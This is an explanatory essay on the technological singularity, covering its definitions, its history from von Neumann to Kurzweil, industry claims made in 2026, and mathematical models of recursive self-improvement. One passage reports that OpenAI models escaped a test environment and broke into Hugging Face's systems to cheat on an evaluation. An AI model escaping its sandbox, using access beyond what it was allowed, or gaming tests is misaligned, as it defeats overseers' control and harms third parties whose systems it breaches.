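# The technological singularity and the fear of a self-enhancing elite

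## What the technological singularity means

The technological singularity, usually called "the singularity", is a hypothetical point at which growth in intelligence or technology feeds on itself so strongly that people can no longer predict or control events. In the best-known version, engineers build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines. That machine designs a better one, and as the process repeats, machines soon become far more intelligent than people. In other versions, people use drugs, genetics or electronics to enhance their own intelligence. Still others involve no superhuman minds, only technical change that keeps getting faster.

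The term comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains that the function here is the rate of progress. Physicists also use the word for the centre of a black hole, which gave the subject a second image, the event horizon. This is the boundary around a black hole that no signal from inside can cross. The first image is about how fast change happens, and the second is about how far ahead anyone can see. Much of the confusion over the term comes from switching between them.

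### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The mathematician John von Neumann is the first person known to have used the term in this sense. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about the acceleration of technology, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Von Neumann did not mention thinking machines in the remark, and the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, thought he had ordinary progress in mind.

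In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

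Vinge gave the idea its present name in a 1983 opinion article and brought it to a wide audience ten years later with a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He based his argument on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run what-ifs in their heads. A mind that could do this much faster than we do would be as far beyond us as we are beyond the animals, and it could use its lead to create still greater minds more quickly. Vinge considered superhuman minds essential to the singularity. Without them, he wrote, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

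Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, popularized the term in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He expects an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029. He predicts the singularity for 2045, when he expects people to multiply their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. He stood by both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, collected several of the forecasts then in circulation and added a cautious one of his own. Here they are with two more from the roboticist Hans Moravec:

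| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not before the end of the 20th century |
| Moravec | 1988 | Computers powerful enough for human-level AI | Before 2010 |
| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 |
| Yudkowsky | 1996 | The singularity | By 2021 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Human-level AI, then intelligence far beyond it | By 2040, then by 2050 |
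| Kurzweil | 2005 and 2024 | Human-level AI, then merger with it | 2029, then 2045 |
| Chalmers | 2010 | Human-level AI | Probably before 2100, but a surprise before about 2040 |

Good's date passed without anyone building the machine he predicted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, later marked his 1996 article "obsolete" and stopped endorsing its estimate. Vinge's window has four years left. In 2010, Kurzweil scored his own past predictions at 86 percent accurate, while some independent estimates were much lower, as *Machines of Loving Grace* notes.

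The forecasters were also predicting different events. Human-level AI, greater-than-human intelligence and a merger of people with machines could easily arrive decades apart, or one could arrive without the others. The forecasters used different methods too. Vinge and the early Yudkowsky extrapolated trends in computer hardware, while Kurzweil based his forecast on when engineers might be able to emulate a whole human brain. Chalmers distrusted the hardware method because he thought software was the bottleneck.

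### Three ideas under one name

By 2007 the word covered so many claims that Yudkowsky sorted the people using it into three schools.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change, which holds that technology improves at an increasing rate, and that the increase is smooth enough to predict the dates of future advances by extending the curve.

Vinge represents the event-horizon view of the singularity, which holds that forecasting fails once minds much smarter than ours control events, because predicting exactly what such a mind would do requires being about as smart as it is. Vinge said his fellow science-fiction writers had felt this first. They could once set their fantasies millions of years in the future, but now their most careful extrapolations ran into "an opaque wall" much nearer the present.

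Good's school, the intelligence explosion, centers on a feedback loop in which minds improve the intelligence they use to make improvements. It doesn't imply that progress will follow a smooth curve, and it doesn't strictly require the future to be unforeseeable.

Yudkowsky complained that people treat the three claims as one idea when they conflict. Kurzweil, for example, has machines reaching the human level in 2029 and the same trend continuing for another sixteen years until the merger in 2045. If Good was right, the curve should bend sharply upward once machines can take over the research. If Vinge was right, nobody in 2005 could have predicted what 2045 would be like. One can hold weaker versions of all three at once (change is speeding up, machines will increasingly join in the work, forecasts will get worse), but they lose most of what made each claim interesting.

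Chalmers instead distinguishes three senses of "singularity" by how much each one claims. In the loose sense, it refers to ever-faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, which he regards as the core one, it is an intelligence explosion through Good's loop. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence become infinite within a finite time, as they would if each generation of machines took half as long as the last to produce its successor and nothing limited the process. Chalmers grants that physics would limit it, but he thinks the name is still fair if intelligence rises far beyond the human range in a short time.

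This report uses the moderate sense from here on. "Intelligence explosion" means Good's loop running in machines, and "the singularity" means the point at which a self-reinforcing loop, in machines or in people, carries events beyond human prediction and control. Fast change without such a loop does not qualify, and growth does not have to be infinite.

### Intelligence, superintelligence and enhancement

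All of this assumes that a system can be more or less intelligent. Chalmers makes the assumption explicit by supposing a measure that gives every system, human or artificial, a value. The measure depends only on behaviour, so a machine with superb outputs and no inner life would still count as intelligent. He treats speed separately, so running the same mind faster does not make it more intelligent. Vinge drew a similar line between "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running faster, and "strong superhumanity", which is different in kind. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

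A single measure of intelligence is convenient, but it doesn't fit the AI systems of 2026 well. In July a model from the AI company Anthropic helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open for decades. In the same period, according to Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, Anthropic reported that its models still had large gaps in judgement when choosing their own goals. AI plainly exceeds human intelligence in some abilities but not in others, so anyone who wants to know whether Vinge's forecast has come true has to decide first which abilities count.

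*Superintelligence* is an intellect far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field. For Chalmers, a superintelligent system is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. He also describes an intermediate stage, in which a machine is more intelligent than any person but by a smaller margin.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which a system's gains in ability make it better at producing further gains. The economist Anton Korinek describes it, for AI, as models becoming capable of training even better descendant models. In *Reckoning with the future; and a singularity story*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) compares it to a 3D printer that could print its own finer print head with no outside technology. Working without outside help is the hardest part. Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, but people are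 involved at every step. The strong claim is that systems can keep improving themselves without people.

*Human enhancement* means raising a person's abilities beyond the normal range with drugs, genetics, implants or other technology. A drug that gave its users a better memory than any human has ever had would count, but spectacles that restore ordinary eyesight don't. Enhancement could in principle also be recursive, if the enhanced person used the extra ability to devise the next enhancement.

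### Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence

Vinge did not think the singularity had to come from AI. He listed four ways in which science might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

1. Someone develops computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.
3. The interface between a person and a computer becomes so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent.
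4. Biologists find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

In the third and fourth routes, the superhuman being is a person, or at least started out as one. The second is a mixed case, since the users are part of what becomes superhuman. The first three routes depend on better computer hardware, which is why Vinge felt able to put dates on them. The fourth depends on biology, for which he offered no comparable trend.

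Vernor Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces *intelligence amplification*, in contrast to AI. The term now covers any attempt to reach superhuman intelligence by extending human minds instead of building separate ones. Vinge thought this approach was probably much easier. He reasoned that evolution has already solved the hardest problems in the human case, so building on ourselves ought to be simpler than working out what we are and then constructing it from nothing. Some of his examples were modest, such as his 1993 suggestion that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. Others were a long way off, such as raising animal embryos with access to simulated neural structures so that the brain would develop around the connection.

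He had hoped that amplification would also be the safer approach, but he ended up unsure, partly because of how it might affect relations between people who had it and people who didn't.

A fifth route is *uploading*, which means copying a person's mind into a computer that reproduces the workings of the brain. Chalmers discusses it at length. It blurs the line between the human routes and the machine one, because an upload would be both a person and a program.

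### The declarations of 2026

In 2026 several people in and around the AI industry said that the singularity had started or was close. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on July 22. Three other declarations included enough explanation to compare with the definitions.

In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, took him to mean that AI had crossed the threshold at which it can improve itself, which would be the moderate sense of the term. But Altman's words don't clearly go that far. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already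 in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he talked about a moment that he and his colleagues used to discuss at the lunch table without taking it seriously, and about an exponential curve with no single tipping point.

Altman was more explicit in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He also described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which he distinguished from an AI system updating its own code completely autonomously. He predicted AI systems with novel scientific insights by 2026 and robots doing physical tasks in the real world by 2027. The vocabulary is Vinge's, but the content is closer to Kurzweil's, because Altman still makes dated predictions about what lies beyond the horizon.

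In the loose sense, Altman's claim is easy to grant, perhaps too easy. Quiroz-Gutierrez points out that if the transformation can begin while daily life still seems normal, any new capability can be taken as a sign of it. In the moderate sense, Altman's own evidence showed that the claim fell short in July. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, pointed to Altman's earlier remark that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. He added, as Shivam reports, that someone falling into a black hole may be unable to tell from the inside when the crossing happens. That is a fair defence of the idea of a gentle singularity, but it helps Altman less, because he would be in no better position than anyone else to announce the crossing.

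Much of the argument at the time was about a different event, which OpenAI had disclosed days before the podcast. Its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in an attempt to cheat on an evaluation. The author James Barrat cited the break-in as a reason to agree with Altman. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, replied that a real singularity would involve AI setting its own goals and sustaining itself, and that neither had happened. Both men seem to me to overlook the definitions of the singularity.

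I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion requires a machine that can design better machines, and a perfectly obedient machine could meet that requirement. A break-in by an AI system may be alarming, but it doesn't meet the requirement because it doesn't involve designing a better machine.

The payments company Stripe (2026) told its investors on August 19 that it had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" and had run the business on that basis since. Its leaders called the term fuzzy and perhaps overworked, and distanced themselves from "millenarian forecasts". They meant "a large inflection in long-run trends", and gave the example of a huge increase in the rate at which people start new firms. They had tried out the idea in the spring, in Stripe's *Opening remarks and product keynote* (2026), on what they called day 119 of the singularity. The speaker admitted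 to being a bit tongue in cheek, "but only a bit", and showed a chart of new businesses launching on Stripe each month, which rose steeply from the start of the year.

This is accelerating change, measured in one economic series. The letter's remark that the world is becoming harder to predict faintly echoes the event horizon idea, but nothing in the letter involves a loop of self-improving minds. The evidence for acceleration is also limited, because the chart counts only firms that chose Stripe and so mixes growth in new businesses with growth in Stripe's share of them. The same chart shows an earlier jump at the start of the pandemic, after which the numbers never returned to their old level, and no one took that jump as the start of a singularity. If the new firms are real and result from AI, they fit Vinge's description of technical riches without superhuman minds at least as well as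 they fit his singularity.

Gizmodo's *What If This Was How You Found Out The Singularity Has Begun?* (2026) objected that the people making these announcements tend to have a financial stake in them. That is a good reason to check the evidence, but it doesn't determine whether the announcements are true. Stripe was at least candid about how little it meant by "singularity."

Jack Clark's claim is the most serious of the three. On October 17 he gave the Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. "I believe that this year we've gained convincing evidence that it has now begun," he said of the singularity (quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion*, 2026). Two days later he published the text as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026), where he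 wrote more modestly of the singularity's "early stages" and pointed to AI that now works at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously.

Like Altman in his essay, and unlike Stripe, Clark described a loop in which better AI helps researchers make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and those improvements allow more capable AI. This self-reinforcing growth brings him close to the moderate sense. But whereas Good's machine would leave its designers behind, Clark's loop still includes people. He expects human scientists to become more powerful as each supervises hundreds or thousands of artificial experts.

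In May, Clark gave the stronger version, in which an AI system can train a more powerful successor with no human involvement, a 30 percent chance by 2027 and about 60 percent by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026). In a lecture at Oxford, he gave December 2028 as a tentative date for systems that design their own successors. Unless he had changed his mind drastically by October, he was not telling the IMF that AI could already do this.

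The most extreme economic scenario in his lecture has American output rising from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030, or roughly 9 percent a year. That would be astonishing for a rich country, but it is still far from a singularity in the strict sense, where the curve goes to infinity.

So Clark's claim holds if a singularity can begin while people are still doing part of the work, but not if it begins only when they are no longer needed. The choice between these definitions is partly about words, but it also concerns speed, because a loop that depends on people for some step can run only as fast as they complete that step.

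## How runaway self-improvement is supposed to work

The idea of machines that build better machines is older than Good's 1965 paper. In the late 1940s von Neumann wondered why machines seem to build only things simpler than themselves, while living things have evolved into more complex ones. He suspected that a machine needs some minimum number of parts before it can build one more capable than itself, and that machines with fewer parts can build only simpler ones. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, quote his remark that the process "can become explosive". In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good also wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur once a machine could design a better one.

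Whether an explosion happens, and what kind, depends on how big each improvement would be and how long it would take, which neither remark covers.

### The argument in three premises

Chalmers rewrote Good's paragraph as a formal argument, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. The argument runs:

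1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters (the equivalence premise).
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, absent defeaters (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, absent defeaters (the amplification premise).
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument could be sound even if every Kurzweil-style forecast turned out wrong.

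A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a law against the research and a lack of interest. The definition is deliberately narrow, because the conclusion would be nearly trivial if "defeater" meant anything that prevents a singularity. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motives. People might decide not to build AI+, or an AI+ might be intelligent enough to see that creating a successor is against its interests.

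Chalmers offers two arguments for the equivalence premise. The first is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate closely, and that the emulation would behave intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that evolution may have been extremely lucky, since the question can only be asked on planets where intelligence evolved. In a 2012 reply to his commentators, Chalmers reduced the evolutionary argument to a secondary role. The AI systems of 2026 have made this dispute somewhat less urgent.

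The extension premise depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible because, as Chalmers points out, better sex would not give us more intelligent babies. Brain emulation is not extendible either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is still only a copy of that brain. But if a learning algorithm produces a human-level system, its designers can probably improve the algorithm or train it for longer.

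The amplification premise uses Good's own reasoning. If the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio, it should be able to build a system that exceeds it by at least the same ratio, which can do the same in turn. If each generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means 100 times the human level, 49 generations are enough to reach it.

### The proportionality thesis

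That step assumes what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. This is much stronger than the claim that smarter machines design smarter machines. Suppose a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each machine is still smarter than its designer, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

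The thesis could also fail because intelligence has a ceiling not far above us, or because more intelligent systems are not much better at design. Chalmers doubts the ceiling, since it would be odd if evolution had only recently reached the limit of what is possible. He takes diminishing returns more seriously, but answers that small differences in ability can produce large differences in what people design. He compares Alan Turing, who designed a computer, with an average person, who did not. This comparison supports the view that a little more ability can yield a far better product, but it doesn't bear on whether each system can design a better designer than itself, dozens of times in a row, without the margin shrinking, as the thesis requires.

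The AI researcher Drew McDermott argued that a series of ever-smaller gains will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his own definitions exclude such a series because they require each step to be at least a fixed size. That is correct, but it leaves open whether machines could keep taking steps of that size, and Chalmers admits he has no knockdown argument that they could. He thought the whole case might depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries focused on it. The philosopher David Thorstad has since argued at length that the growth would slow.

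A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences proposed a neat test of the thesis. A superteacher would surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities, including training teachers. It could therefore train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably be a 'teaching explosion'". This is Good's wording with the nouns changed, yet almost nobody believes it. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 percent better may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns anyway. A defender of Good can answer that AI designers may redesign the pupil's brain as well as the lessons. That answer may be sound, but it is a claim about AI engineering, and Good's paragraph contains no evidence for it.

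In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated self-improvement as an investment and asked how much intelligence a system gets back when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. He borrowed his scale from nuclear physics, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new neutrons that result from each neutron. If the equivalent factor for intelligence is well below one, the result is an "intelligence fizzle", in which each round of improvement yields less than the one before and progress soon stalls. A factor slightly above one produces "intelligence combustion", a faster version of ordinary economic growth, and a factor far above one produces an explosion.

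Yudkowsky said he was not arguing by analogy, since uranium atoms are not intelligent, but his example shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes as well as on its return. In Enrico Fermi's reactor in Chicago in 1942, the multiplication factor was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons came late, from the gradual breakdown of fission products. Without that delay, the same factor would have doubled the level every tenth of a second, more than a thousand times faster.

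### The growth equation

Most recent models of self-improvement start from one equation. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it in the form

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is some measure of an AI system's capability, dA/dt is the rate at which A increases, and k is a constant. The exponent r expresses the returns: how much faster improvement gets when the system improves. At r = 0, capability makes no difference to the rate of progress, and A grows in a straight line. Between 0 and 1, more capable systems make faster progress, but doubling A less than doubles the rate. Growth is faster than a straight line and slower than exponential. At exactly 1, doubling A doubles the rate, which gives exponential growth with a constant doubling time. Above 1, doubling A more than doubles the rate, and A follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date.

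The difference is easiest to see in numbers. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at first by 10 percent a year in every case:

| r | Years to reach 2 | To reach 4 | To reach 8 | To reach 16 | To reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8.3 | 20 | 36.6 | 60 | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 | 27.7 | Never |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 9.4 | 10 |

For the first five years an observer would have trouble telling these apart. After ten, one of them has ceased to make sense.

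Human population growth is a rough precedent for hyperbolic growth. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which is the r = 2 case. Growth has slowed since the 1960s, so a hyperbola can fit a process for a very long time and then stop fitting. Ord suspects that nobody in the field expects A to actually reach infinity, and that they expect the equation to describe an important part of the rise before other factors dominate.

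What decides r? The usual starting point is a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = k × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is at most 1, which allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their output. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and because it is greater than zero, every advance makes the next one harder. With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is less than 1, and technology can't even grow exponentially. Jones attributed the real economy's exponential growth to exponential growth in the number of people.

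AI changes the model because the researchers can be copies of the technology. If AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the available computing power, C, times the efficiency with which AI uses it, A. Replacing L with C × A gives an exponent of 1 − β from the old term plus λ from the new one:

r = 1 + λ − β

So r exceeds 1 whenever λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra research labour from a gain in efficiency outweighs the extra difficulty of the next idea. Suppose, for illustration, that λ is 0.6. If β is 0.4, the percentage growth rate rises by about 15 percent with every doubling of A, and the curve heads for infinity. If β is 0.8, the growth rate falls by about 13 percent with every doubling, and there is no explosion. A modest error in measuring how fast ideas get harder can therefore reverse the answer. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*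 attributes the disagreement among experts to such errors, since the estimates so far come from flawed data and models.

Another problem is that, with A as efficiency, the model describes a growing workforce of AI researchers who never get any smarter. Ord calls this a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because an AI workforce could also spend some of its effort on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would if that worked better. Even so, the model doesn't capture Good's actual idea.

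### Solomonoff's doublings

The best-known worked example goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In the simplified version that Ord presents, computing speed doubles every two years, thanks to the work of human engineers. Then AI takes over the engineering. When computers become twice as fast, so do the AI engineers, who now need only one year for the next doubling. The one after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

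2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

because each term covers half of the distance that remains to four. By the end of the fourth year there have been infinitely many doublings. This was also the reasoning in the 1996 article that Yudkowsky later marked obsolete.

The series becomes hard to believe near its end. The first ten doublings, which make computers about a thousand times faster, finish a day and a half before the four years are up. The AI engineers then have about 17 hours for the eleventh, in which they must design a new generation of chips, manufacture them and start running on them. Ord adds that maintaining the historical rate of progress in chips has taken more and more labour and money, which the series ignores.

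In Solomonoff's own model, which is more careful but less tidy, money buys machines that join the human computer scientists, and the cost of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the combined community. The cost halves every four years at the start, and every two years once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. When the community is large, its growth rate is proportional to the square of its size, which is the r = 2 case again. If a year's spending could buy, at starting prices, as much capacity as the whole human community has, the model reaches what he called the "infinity point" in 4.6 years. With a tenth of the spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long because most of the growth in capacity comes from the falling cost of computing.

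Solomonoff preferred the middle case. Based on his estimate of hardware costs, growth would start in 2025 and reach infinity in 2036. He didn't believe it would actually become infinite, because such results usually mean the equations are no longer valid, but he expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold before the equations failed.

In the simplified series, the machines get faster but not more intelligent. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion, though the two together would produce a singularity in his strict sense. Speed alone might still matter enormously. In his reply, Chalmers imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He suggests that the gap between such a being and us would be at least as large as the gap between us and dogs, if not mice.

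### Generation time

Ord shows that growth faster than exponential does not always reach infinity in a finite time, although it does for powers of A.

He starts by letting the rate of improvement be any function f(A), so a small gain in A takes time proportional to 1/f(A). If the sum of those times from the starting level to infinity is finite, it gives the date of the singularity. The sum is finite when f(A) is A to the power of 1.001, but infinite when f(A) is A × log(A). In the second case, A grows doubly exponentially, which is faster than any exponential because log(A) keeps rising. A might go from 10 to 100, then to 10,000 and then to 100 million at equal intervals, but it is finite on every date.

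This could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each became slightly more productive as the community grew, in proportion to the logarithm of A. Ord found that Kurzweil, who did the most to popularize the singularity, had already preferred this form because he couldn't see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Kurzweil therefore didn't expect a singularity in the mathematical sense. On its own, though, A × log(A) is a curiosity, because any extra difficulty in finding ideas would probably push growth back below exponential.

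The more important assumption in the equations so far is that improvement is continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. Real improvement comes in rounds, because somebody or something has to design a better system, build it and put it to work before it can contribute to its successor. If each round adds A² to A, a starting value of 1 grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity in the time that the stepwise version takes to get from 1 to 2. However fast the stepwise version grows, a finite number of rounds with a finite gain in each produces a finite total.

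A system can reach infinity by a given date only if it completes infinitely many rounds before then. Ord calls the duration of one round the *generation time*, a term he takes from population biology, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. Singular growth is impossible if the generation time can't fall below some minimum above zero. The generation time must shrink fast enough for the total length of all the rounds to stay finite, which Ord calls the "Zeno condition", after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet this condition because they add up to two years. Rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also become as short as you like, but their total length has no limit, so infinitely many of them take forever.

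If the rounds do shrink fast enough, the gains need only add up without limit to produce a singularity, even if each gain is smaller than the last. Ord compares two loops. In the first, each round multiplies A by 2 to the power of A, but there is never a singularity because the generation time falls only as 1/n, where n is the number of the round. In the second, the nth round adds only 1/n to A, but there is a singularity because the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01.

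Solomonoff's series passes the test because each round takes half as long as the one before. Ord estimates that rounds in AI research take anywhere from decades (for a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology) through months (for better methods of training a model from scratch) to seconds (for changes to the software around a finished model). The very short rounds change only a small part of what makes an AI system a good researcher, so he expects their gains to run out quickly unless the slower parts improve as well. He thinks it highly unlikely that the length of a round can get arbitrarily close to zero. Human involvement, as in Clark's picture of scientists supervising artificial experts, would set a minimum length, but so would chip factories and training runs.

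### The shape of an explosion

If the generation time falls for a while and then hits a floor, growth should pass through recognizable stages. Ord numbers four of them from zero:

- Phase 0: people do all the research, and A grows exponentially at a human pace.
- Phase 1: AI takes over more of the research and the generation time drops towards machine speeds. The growth rate itself climbs, so growth is faster than exponential.
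- Phase 2: AI does everything and the generation time has reached its floor. Growth is exponential again, at a far higher rate.
- Phase 3: A approaches some upper limit, and the curve flattens.

As an invented example, suppose each round doubles A, the first takes a year, and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. If rounds could keep getting shorter forever, infinitely many would fit into ten years. If no round can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after a little over nine years. From then on A doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year, until it nears a limit. This is not a singularity in the strict sense, but the difference might not matter to people living through it.

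Ord states that the return to exponential growth in phase 2 assumes each round multiplies A by a constant factor. If the factor kept rising, the growth rate would keep rising too, even with the generation time at its floor. If the factor fell, the exponential phase might never appear. The phases therefore still rely on the proportionality thesis. A floor on the generation time prevents A from becoming infinite in finite time, but how much each round achieves remains as uncertain as it was for Chalmers.

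The limit in phase 3 need not be the greatest possible intelligence either. An explosion could stop at the limits of silicon chips or neural networks, or earlier because the training data lack some kinds of knowledge. Two explosions with different starting points might end at different levels of intelligence.

None of this is easy to detect while it is happening. If a company's key measure grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, someone using the standard equation would see a hyperbola. But if the growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, growth would be faster than exponential and still never reach a singularity. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on its whole course, so measurements over a limited period can provide evidence but can't settle the question without strong assumptions. Ord suggests requiring the leading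 AI companies to report their generation times, which would at least show how much shorter the rounds of improvement had become.

His most practical warning applies even if singular growth is impossible. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up stayed at ten, the growth curve would keep its old shape, with no explosion, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. Safety research and political deliberation might not speed up to match. A rival three months behind the leader would be two and a half years behind at the old rate, which may help explain how an early lead could last.

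### What the curve measures

A has stood for "capability" throughout, but there is no direct way to measure capability, and Ord finds it remarkably unclear what A should be.

The most convenient measure of progress is efficiency, meaning how little computing power a system needs to reach a given level of performance. The computing power needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, according to figures in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, by the research organization Forethought. New abilities are much harder to measure. OpenAI made ChatGPT by modifying an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold useful conversations and giving it a simple interface, and nobody knows how to quantify that improvement. Forethought thinks such gains may have mattered more than the gains in efficiency.

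Even an agreed measure of intelligence can use different scales, and the choice affects whether progress looks linear or exponential. Chess ratings are the standard example. In presenting the case for an intelligence fizzle, Yudkowsky notes that a chess program's Elo rating rises only linearly as its computing power grows exponentially, which looks like severely diminishing returns. But Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the program's odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. Chalmers saw that his own argument had this weakness. A measure of intelligence that makes it work can usually be rescaled into one that makes it fail, so he could only ask for a measure that fits our intuitions.

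The date of a singularity depends less on the choice of scale. If A goes to infinity on some day, the logarithm of A goes to infinity on the same day, so switching between those scales can't create or remove a singularity, though switching to a scale with a maximum can. Suppose a system completes each hour of work without error 99 percent of the time. It will average about 100 hours between failures. At 99.9 percent it will average 1,000 hours, and at 100 percent it will never fail. The time between failures has become infinite while reliability has risen by one percentage point. Ord compares this with the black hole's event horizon, where the original equations also seemed to go to infinity. Physicists needed decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates.

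The time horizon, a popular measure from the AI evaluator METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of task in the test at any length with perfect reliability. That would not mean unlimited intelligence, and it might not even mean human intelligence in every area, because the test leaves out abilities such as creativity and learning from few examples. Another model could still be better at the same work by solving harder problems with far less computing power.

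Chalmers dropped the word "intelligence" to avoid assuming that it has a single scale. His argument requires only some capacity that amplifies itself, such as skill at programming AI systems, and a link between that capacity and the ones people care about, such as doing science, waging war or being happy. He found the link more plausible for science than for happiness. Ord's doubt about time horizons concerns the self-amplifying capacity. Time horizons measure how long a model can keep working, but a model that can work forever without a mistake may still take just as long to produce its successor.

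## Reasons to think the growth would stall, and the replies

The most thorough case against an intelligence explosion comes from the philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a working paper later published in *Philosophical Studies*. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines may come close to the human level, but he disputes the claim that self-improving machines would then soon be hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

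An objection can refute that claim without ruling out a smaller explosion. In the growth equation, no explosion happens if the exponent r stays at or below 1. If r is above 1 for a while, something may still cap the speed of the growth or end it early, but the world could change a great deal before then.

### The burden of proof

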